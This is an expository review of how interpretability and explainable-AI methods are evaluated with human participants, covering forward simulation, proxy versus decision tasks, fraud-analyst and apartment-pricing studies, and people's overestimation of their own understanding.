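# Validity pitfalls in human-subject evaluations of interpretability

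## How researchers measure whether people understand what a model has learned

Interpretability researchers try to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Many of them call their field explainable AI, or XAI. A modern model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading those numbers, so researchers build explanations of models, and some test with human participants whether the explanations work.

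In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or show a system to a human "in understandable terms", so the natural way to test it is an experiment with people. One reason they gave for wanting interpretability is that engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and lawmakers cannot write every kind of unfairness into a formula. Understanding how a model reaches its outputs lets people look for such problems directly, but people who only think they understand the model may miss the problems and approve it.

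### A channel that seems to respond to dogs

In a network trained to label photographs, for example, researchers can record how each internal component, or unit, responds to any photograph. A unit's activation is the number that measures how strongly it responds to an input. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that all compute the same pattern at different positions in the image), or a sparse-autoencoder feature. Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second network that re-describes the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

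Suppose a researcher runs a hundred thousand photographs through a network and sorts them by the activation of one channel. The activation is 9 for a photograph of a spaniel, 8 for a terrier and nearly 0 for a teapot. The photographs at the top of the list, called the channel's top-activating examples, show dogs. The channel might detect dogs, which is the obvious reading, or it might respond to fur, wet black noses or the lawns where people photograph their pets. The top-activating examples could look much the same in each case.

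An explanation is anything a researcher shows a person to convey how a model or a unit behaves. For the dog channel, it could be the top nine photographs, the sentence "responds to dogs", or a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image made by adjusting pixels until the activation is as high as possible. For the network's final label, researchers often use a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photograph that supposedly mattered most.

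### What participants see and do

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a model is to ask them. For example, a participant sees a photograph, the model's label and a heatmap, then rates their agreement with a few statements on a scale. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) quote typical statements such as "I understand the admission algorithm" and "I can predict how the model will behave". In a variant, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this variant as a basic, quantitative test of face validity (whether something appears right on the surface).

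Self-reported, or subjective, understanding is how well a person says they understand the model. Demonstrated, or objective, understanding is what they can do, such as correctly predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, because comparing them shows who is over- or under-confident. Researchers don't often do this. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies, and its table lists 22 that measured subjective understanding, 25 that measured objective understanding, and only nine that measured both.

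In another measurement, participants name what a channel's top-activating photographs have in common, either by typing a label or by picking one from a list. Researchers then check whether different people arrive at the same label, or whether a second group finds that it fits. A participant who types "dogs" for the dog channel has described the photographs correctly, but whether the label also describes the channel depends on how the channel responds to photographs the participant never saw.

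In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output for a given input. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is wrong. If the network labels a husky in the snow "wolf", a participant who predicts "wolf" scores a point. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a harder task, counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees an input and an output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different output. They count as forward simulation an older test of topic models, which are programs that sort the words of a large text collection into themes. In that test, the experimenter adds an unrelated word to a theme, and a participant who can find it has presumably understood the theme.

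Researchers who study single units use a version of forward simulation with two images. It comes from psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In the experiments of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw reference images at the sides of the screen, which explained the unit, and two query images in the centre. They had to choose which query image also strongly activated the unit. For the dog channel, a participant might see nine dogs at the sides, and a poodle and a lamp post in the centre. The references were sometimes natural photographs and sometimes synthetic images. One of the two experiments also included control trials without references, to measure how well people scored without an explanation.

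*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) ranked photographs by how strongly they activated a unit, then used the ranking to choose images for its trials. To build twenty trials for one unit, the procedure divided the top 180 photographs into nine bands of twenty and gave each trial one reference photograph from every band, so that no trial got stronger references than another. The next twenty photographs in the ranking became the query images. The same steps, starting from the lowest-ranked photograph, selected images from the bottom of the ranking. Crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online platform, answered each trial three times.

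*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a different task with 191 participants recruited through Prolific. The two query images were copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy, the researchers placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most. Participants answered "Which of the two query images is more favored by the machine?" With the dog channel, one copy might hide the dog's face and the other a patch of grass. This question is more specific than choosing between a poodle and a lamp post, since the participant has to know which part of the scene matters.

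*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the usual score for a neuron, the percentage of participants who pick the correct image. Raw percentages look better than they are because somebody who guesses will be right half the time. If a participant knows the answer on a fraction *k* of trials and guesses on the rest, their expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer on only 60% of trials. A score of 15 or more out of 20 is unlikely to be luck, since a guesser gets it only about 2% of the time, but it doesn't show how the participant got the answers right.

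In a decision task, people make their own decisions with the model's advice and explanation available, rather than answering questions about the model as in all the tests above. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes one that researchers ran with Feedzai, a financial start-up. Professional fraud analysts saw the details of an online purchase, the model's score and an explanation of that score, then approved or declined the purchase. The researchers used past purchases, so they knew which had been fraudulent. They compared the analysts' performance with a baseline in which analysts saw the score but no explanation. Analysts may not need to be able to predict the model to do well on this task, and being able to predict it may not help them catch more fraud.

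### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and most later work has kept their three categories.

In application-grounded evaluation, real people do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses or fraud analysts reviewing purchases. They may do the full task or a shortened version that busy experts will agree to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task. They concede that these studies are hard work but value them because they directly test what the system is meant to do.

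Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Forward simulation and the two-image test belong here. Lay participants can do them, which makes the study cheaper and the sample bigger, and the researcher can control things that a hospital ward would not allow, such as how long people look at the explanation. A task of this sort is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the use the explanation is meant to serve. (Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves apply the word "proxy" to measurements without people.)

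Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes a formal property that is assumed to go with interpretability, such as the number of input features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is reasonable when experiments with people have already shown that models of the same class are interpretable, when a method is too immature to test on people, or when such an experiment would be unethical.

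The scheme depends on links between the categories. A human-grounded study is supposed to "maintain the essence of the target application", but in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which features of a task it must keep to do so. They proposed filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, then using machine learning to look for hidden factors that make some tasks alike. They guessed that these factors might include how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the model's general patterns. They expected the table to be expensive because each cell needs its own study in a real application. Without it, researchers rely on judgement when they use results from a proxy task to make claims about practice, and later experiments found cases where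 success on the proxy did not carry over to decisions.

### Construct validity and external validity

These evaluations can lack construct validity or external validity, two terms long used in psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

Suppose participants score 95% on the dog channel. If they picked whichever query image looked most like the references, without forming any idea of what the channel responds to, the test has a construct validity problem. If they did form a correct idea, but they are students with unlimited time and the intended users are engineers hunting for a fault, the test may lack external validity. A realistic setting fixes only the external validity problem. For example, fraud analysts may catch more fraud with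 explanations on the screen because the extra text slows them down and makes them reread the purchase details.

"Understanding" is also loosely defined. In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, and urged researchers to separate understanding of the explanation, of the output and of the model. A participant who can repeat that the heatmap highlights the ears has understood the explanation, but not necessarily the output or the model. The same seminar report distinguishes a driver's functional understanding of a car from a mechanic's structural understanding. Forward simulation tests something closer to functional understanding. That may be all a user needs, but a researcher who claims to have found out how a network works internally needs evidence of structural understanding.

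A practical way to probe construct validity is to ask what besides understanding could have produced a score. For the dog channel, this could be, for example, visual matching, a lucky choice of easy images, or prior knowledge of how photographs of dogs look. A score's inflation is the amount by which it overstates the understanding it is taken to measure, and a control condition can measure part of it. Suppose chance is 50%, and people score 90% with reference images and 70% without any. Half of the 40 points above chance then came from something other than the explanation. For ratings, a similar control is a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information.

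### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can also fail because it is wrong about the model, even if every participant understands it perfectly. Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness, sometimes called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately it reflects what determines the model's output. Suppose the photo-labelling network has learned to output "dog" whenever it detects a lawn. A heatmap highlighting the dog's face would be plausible but unfaithful. Many participants would probably give a low rating to a heatmap highlighting the grass, even though it would be faithful.

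Ratings cannot distinguish an explanation that is faithful to the model from one that is merely plausible. Participants who rate a heatmap for a network's "dog" label cannot see the network's computation, so they judge whether the heatmap matches how they would recognise a dog. Forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, is a better test because their predictions are scored against the actual output. It is still only a partial safeguard, because if the network labels most dogs correctly, participants who ignore the heatmap and name the animal will usually be right.

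Some researchers have a different aim for explanations. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI told the same seminar that an explanation is an argument for why a conclusion is valid, and "does not necessarily reflect what the model did". This aim makes sense if the user wants to decide whether to accept the answer, but such an argument doesn't help a user predict what the model will do next unless it happens to match the model's behaviour. Clark's own list of things to evaluate includes whether the explanation helps the user predict answers to other questions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations presented as reflecting a model must be verifiably consistent with it, or with the particular behaviour they target. They add that faithfulness is not enough, since a correct explanation may still be too coarse to give anyone insight.

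### How common such studies are, and how sound

Most papers on explainable AI report no experiment with people, though estimates of the share that do vary considerably. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they spent three months refining a search of titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large bibliographic database. The search found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" near "AI" or "machine learning". They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people scored each paper, and the team removed 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

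This is almost certainly an undercount. The list of testing words does not include "study", so an abstract that mentions a "user study", the field's usual name for such an experiment, is counted only if it also contains one of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues admit that the criteria are imprecise but reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. A second review, *Position* by Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that feature user studies, nearly five times the 128 (this is a different paper from the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which also has "Position" in its title). Those 607 papers would be 3.3% of the same 18,254, but this is only a rough comparison because the two collections come from separate searches.

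The share is higher at the big machine-learning conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The "fewer than 1%" in the headline should not be taken literally, but experiments with people are a minority practice in all of these counts.

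Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed did not compare explanations with a baseline or placebo, and did not closely reflect real users or applications. Most also lacked reproducibility and a discussion of limitations. The missing comparisons are a serious problem because they leave readers unable to tell how much a high score is inflated, if at all. A baseline shows how well participants would have scored anyway, and a placebo shows whether an explanation's content raised a rating or its mere presence did.

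Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues examined did not report how many people took part. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, and many recruited college students to evaluate tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Many papers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the authors' explanation and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly identifies poorly described tasks, studies without context and too little testing with target users as the main problems.

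People who use explanations at work often have trouble evaluating them too. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Fifteen said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and four had run a user study.

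## Predicting the model versus making decisions with its help

Participants in a forward-simulation study have to predict the model's output, which gives them a good reason to study the explanation. In a decision task, they answer a question about the world, such as whether a purchase is fraudulent. The model's answer is usually on the screen beside the explanation, and participants can finish the task without reading the explanation.

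Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that forward simulation is a poor guide to decisions because proxy tasks force participants to think about the explanations. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people avoid mental effort when they can, even when diagnosing patients. Scores on a proxy task therefore reflect what people can learn from an explanation when they have to study it, which may be more than they would learn from it at work. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a related complaint that, in practice, people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them.

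### Two experiments on the fat in food

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with one experiment of each kind. Both used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and the same yes-or-no question, which was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates.

The simulated AI gave two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. A careful reader could use either kind to spot a mistake. For example, the four plates shown for churros with chocolate were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the ingredients listed for a plate with apples and beets included avocados and bacon.

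In the proxy experiment, 183 crowdworkers saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Each person saw twelve plates explained with examples and twelve with ingredient lists. They predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but only 40% or 41% of the time when the explanation contained a mistake. They trusted the AI slightly more when it gave examples (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer that AI for judging the fat content of food. Most also said the ingredient lists took more thinking.

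In the decision experiment, 102 other crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations of both kinds, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. This time the ingredient lists were more popular. Among participants who saw both kinds, 65% put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, 63% preferred it and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they were about equally accurate with either kind (78% and 81%).

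The researchers suspect that effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people had to work through every explanation, so they favoured the easier kind. In the decision task, they could skip a demanding ingredient list and accept the recommendation, and the list may have made the AI look more competent. This is plausible, but the researchers report no measure of attention to the explanations, and they didn't ask about mental effort in the decision experiment.

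A third study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. They behaved more like the participants in the proxy task: eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people engage with them. Only 37% of the crowdworkers preferred examples, and at that rate eight or more people out of eleven would do so only about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, graduate students may have different tastes from crowdworkers. The researchers also noticed that these participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they came with examples, which is the opposite of the online result and hard to explain if paying attention to examples helps people catch errors.

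### How much the reversal proves

The reversal is clearest in participants' stated preferences. Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. The gap of 63% to 48% comes only from the plates the AI got wrong, about three per person for each kind of explanation, and it favours the examples, which participants in the proxy task had preferred. A researcher who chose a design by asking those participants which they preferred would have picked the one that was better for catching errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that preferences in a proxy task don't predict preferences in a decision task, but weaker evidence that a proxy task would lead a researcher to the wrong design.

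The 64% score is also less informative than it looks. Participants in the proxy task could see the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of plates. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would therefore have matched the AI 75% of the time, eleven points above the participants' score. It's hard to conclude much from a tie between two scores when people could have beaten both without an explanation.

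The small control groups matter for a different claim, that explanations raised accuracy in the decision task from 68% to 74%. Only 19 people contributed to the 68%. The reported statistics imply that the test treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates how much evidence the small group provides. The 74% is also no better than the 75% that participants would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The comparisons between examples and ingredient lists don't have this statistical problem, since the same 65 people saw both and the test compared each person with themselves.

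*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it covered simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers control the errors, but these errors came with explanations that gave them away. A real model can be wrong while its explanation looks sensible, and then studying the explanation may not help.

Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, though they give no figures. This makes a fluke less likely, but the experiments still differed in more than the task. One paid participants $2 and the other $5, and the explanations were worded slightly differently because only the decision version stated the AI's answer. A cleaner design would randomly assign people from one pool to the two tasks, or have the same people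 do both.

### The same people doing both tasks

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had the same people predict a model's output and make decisions with its help. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula fitted to past sales. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who had the model first guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

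The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features of the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the formula or just got the result. Every version gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. People who saw the two-feature formula were by far the best at guessing the model's predictions, which is what a forward-simulation test measures.

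Seeing the two-feature formula did not help participants make better decisions. For ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have benefited from following it closely. But people who saw the formula followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden followed theirs. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was much too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the national average gave nearly the same results.

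Buçinca and colleagues' account, that people in a decision task skip the explanation, can't be the whole reason here. These participants had to predict the model's price immediately before making their own estimate, so they had every reason to look at the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers on the screen overloaded people and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Participants also need to know something about apartments to tell that a price is wrong, even if they know exactly how the formula reached it.

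In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were both the worst at guessing the model's predictions and the ones who made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers noticed this only after the fact. Forward simulation may be better at identifying explanations that overwhelm people than at ranking the rest.

### Professional fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts rather than crowdworkers guessing apartment prices, who have little at stake. The analysts reviewed real purchases for which the predictions of a model already in use at an online retailer were uncertain. They judged 200 purchases from the purchase details alone and 200 with the model's risk score added. They then judged 300 with each of three popular explanation methods, LIME, SHAP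 and TreeInterpreter. These methods estimate how much each feature of a purchase raised or lowered the score, and the analysts saw the six most important features in red or green.

The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, without any help from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but lowered their accuracy to 51%. When they also saw explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

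The researchers had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, which was unrealistic. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the same three analysts and new purchases, and tried to make it more realistic. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 purchases for each condition, and let the analysts escalate doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also included two placebo conditions, one with explanations built from randomly chosen features and the other with explanations built from irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

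They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but a shop loses more by approving a fraudulent purchase than by declining an honest one. With the values the team chose, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the encouragement to other fraudsters. Declining an honest $100 purchase costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer worth another $300.

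| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Dollar regret (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
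| Details, score and random features | not tested | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

The last two columns come from the second study. None of the real explanations made a statistically significant difference to any measure of correctness, compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Decisions made with the placebos were about as good as those made with real explanations, but the analysts felt more confident in their decisions with the real explanations.

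Whether the score helped also depended on the measure. The score raised accuracy by about six points but didn't significantly reduce dollar regret, mainly because the analysts caught about the same share of the fraud as before. Accuracy is a strange measure here because, with 15% fraud, approving every purchase would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts achieved in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast when they call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of Jesus and colleagues. They describe the earlier study as attributing a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but that study found no significant gain over the score alone. The effect of the score on accuracy did change direction. Since the team changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample size together, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

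The null result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because only about 75 of the 500 purchases in each condition were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, but the sample is too small to show whether the explanations did harm. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would overstate how fast analysts decide with placebos.

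These studies show how much a result can depend on details even when the users, the data and the job are all real. They can't show that forward simulation would have given the wrong answer, because neither team asked the analysts to predict the model's score.

### Matching papers to reviewers

The group behind the second fraud study also studied peer review, where an organiser has to find a suitable reviewer for each scientific paper. A program gives each candidate an affinity score, which measures how similar the candidate's past writing is to the paper. Because organisers are busy and hard to recruit, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) substituted a simpler task in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. They gave 271 crowdworkers three minutes to pick which of three articles a news summary described, and showed them an affinity score for each article. This is still a decision task,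 because the right answer is the article that matches the summary, not whichever one the program scored highest.

In each of the twelve hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. The program's top choice was right a third of the time, no better than picking at random. Participants who saw only the scores got 46.6% right. This fell to 35.2% with SHAP highlights, which marked the words that raised or lowered the affinity score, and to 36.7% with highlights from a program that picks out an article's key sentences.

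The researchers also built highlights for this task, which marked the sentences in each article most similar to each sentence of the summary. The better of two versions raised accuracy to 58.6% and cut the time per question from 42 seconds to 33. In one question about a volcano in Chile, the answer depended on the detail that river levels had risen. The task-specific method highlighted this detail, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it.

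SHAP highlights show what influenced the program's output, and on the hard questions the program was usually wrong. When the program is wrong, a more faithful explanation may be more likely to direct people to the wrong details. The highlights that helped people most with the decision did not explain the program at all. A forward-simulation test would have measured how well people could predict the affinity scores, and there is no obvious reason those highlights would have helped with that.

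### Good decisions without understanding

Decision tasks can be misleading too. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports an experiment in which explanations of individual predictions did not improve people's decisions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which explanations helped people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. There, explanations seemed to make people accept the AI's answers more often, whether right or wrong. Because the AI was much better at the task than the participants, accepting more of its answers raised their accuracy even if they understood nothing about the AI.

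If an explanation only makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers, they will do better on cases where the AI is right and worse on cases where it is wrong. A researcher can detect this by scoring the two kinds of cases separately, as Buçinca and colleagues did. It also helps to report the score someone would get by always accepting the AI's answer.

### Is predicting the model a minimal requirement?

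Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but concede that results on such tasks "do not necessarily translate" to the performance of people working with an AI. They defend the task as a "minimal requirement" because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no prior knowledge to fall back on, is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. On this view, failing a forward-simulation test counts against an explanation, but an explanation that passes still needs a more demanding test.

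This position is sensible, and it is consistent with the apartment experiments, where people passed the first test but got no benefit in the second. It also saves money. Buçinca and colleagues admit that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the field down, and AIhub reports that the fraud analysts had to take time away from their normal work to take part. Cheap tests that screen out hopeless explanations would be valuable, provided they keep the good ones.

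People often don't need to predict a model to use it well. In a decision task, they can already see the model's answer and have to judge whether to believe it. Someone looking at a plate of churros can see that the AI's examples are all sweet potato fries and reject its recommendation, without being able to predict what it would say about that plate or any other. The results of the two food experiments fit this. With example-based explanations, people predicted the AI correctly only 40% of the time when the explanation was wrong, but other people given the same kind of explanation made the right decision 63% of the time when the AI was wrong. These scores come from different people and slightly different materials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

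Baer and colleagues' defence is stronger in the setting they chose than it would be elsewhere. Their participants predicted how an AI would classify artificial curves that meant nothing to them. With no knowledge of the subject, they couldn't notice an absurd answer, so an explanation could only help them understand the AI. Doctors and fraud analysts know a lot about their subjects, and an explanation may help them just by showing that the model doesn't account for something they know.

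People need to predict a model's output when they must act before seeing it. An engineer deciding whether to release a model has to predict how it will handle untried inputs, and a manager deciding which cases to give it has to predict where it will fail. Forward simulation is close to their real task, although they also need to know what the right output would be. Researchers who want to use the minimal-requirement defence should therefore first say which kind of use the explanation is for.

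### The most an explanation could add

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the explanations may be bad, or the task may be one where even good explanations couldn't help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish these cases using decision theory. It first defines the task as a decision problem, with a set of possible actions, a set of possible facts that the person can't observe, and a score for each combination of action and fact.

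They then calculate two numbers. The first, *R*(∅), is the best average score available to somebody who knows how common each fact is but can't tell one case from another, and so takes the same action every time. The second, *R*(X), is the best average score available to an ideal decision-maker who extracts everything the features of each case reveal. The most that an explanation could add is the difference:

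*R*(X) − *R*(∅)

The running example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy always scores 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.4 on average and doing none scores 0.5, so *R*(∅) is 0.5. Now suppose a scan sorts the patients into two equal groups, with the disease present in 70% of the first and 10% of the second. The ideal doctor does a biopsy on everyone in the first group, scoring 0.7 on average, and on nobody in the second, scoring 0.5. *R*(X) is the average of these, 0.6, so an explanation could add at most 0.1.

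Real doctors would already use some of what the scan shows. If they do a biopsy on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, they average 0.54, so an explanation could add at most 0.06. Explanations that raised the score by 0.03 in a trial would close half of that gap, even though the gain might look disappointing. Guo and colleagues calculate the remaining gap by subtracting from *R*(X) the score an ideal agent could get if it knew only the human decisions. Using real hospital records, they estimated *R*(X) − *R*(∅) for the biopsy problem at about 0.12.

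The formula deliberately leaves out the explanation because of a result that they prove. The usual kind of explanation is computed from the features of the case and the model's output, so it can't contain any information about the patient that these don't. An ideal decision-maker who has the features and the output therefore gains nothing from it. It can help people only because they miss things in the features. Anyone who proposes such an explanation is therefore making a claim, stated or not, about what people miss.

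Guo and colleagues applied the method to two existing studies. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, so they had plenty of room to improve. Heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Most of the benefit apparently did not depend on which words were highlighted, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their analysis would have predicted this before the experiment. They recommend first testing some participants without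 explanations to see what those participants are missing.

They also tried the method on sparse-autoencoder features. The decision-maker had to judge, from the features that mattered most on an input, whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the decision-maker used little of it, and its accuracy rose by at most 4 points even with five features. The decision-maker was a language model standing in for a person, so how people would do is still unknown.

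Some evidence suggests that calculations of this kind predict what happens with real people. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used a related measure of how much an AI's advice adds to what people already know. Across four tasks with 1,088 participants, the measure predicted how much the advice improved people's answers. But four is a small number of tasks, and the participants received the AI's confidence, not an explanation.

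The approach works only if researchers can write down the decision and score it. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, one reader imagined an AI that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol anyway out of indignation. Their decision would be worse by the AI's measure, but they would have learned something they care about that the measure leaves out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers misspecify the decision problem.

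## Ratings of one's own understanding, trust and preference

Researchers can check answers on forward simulation and decision tasks against correct ones, but they have no such check when participants rate their own understanding. These ratings are easy to collect and work with any kind of explanation, but people often misjudge how much they understand and tend to overestimate it.

### Why people overrate their understanding

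The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the best-known demonstration that people overestimate their own understanding in 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they taught participants to use a seven-point scale and had them rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

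In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) list four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their own understanding. People who can name the parts of a system assume that they know how the parts work together. People also overestimate how much of what they have seen they will remember. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how far they are from one. Finally, they rarely practise giving explanations. Chromik and colleagues expected the first of these to matter for AI, because someone who knows which facts about a borrower a model uses may feel that they know how it uses them.

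Fluency, the ease of taking something in, can add to the problem if people treat it as a sign of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, as in an online video. Chromik and colleagues worry about a similar "easiness effect" when simple-looking explanations of single predictions hide a complicated model.

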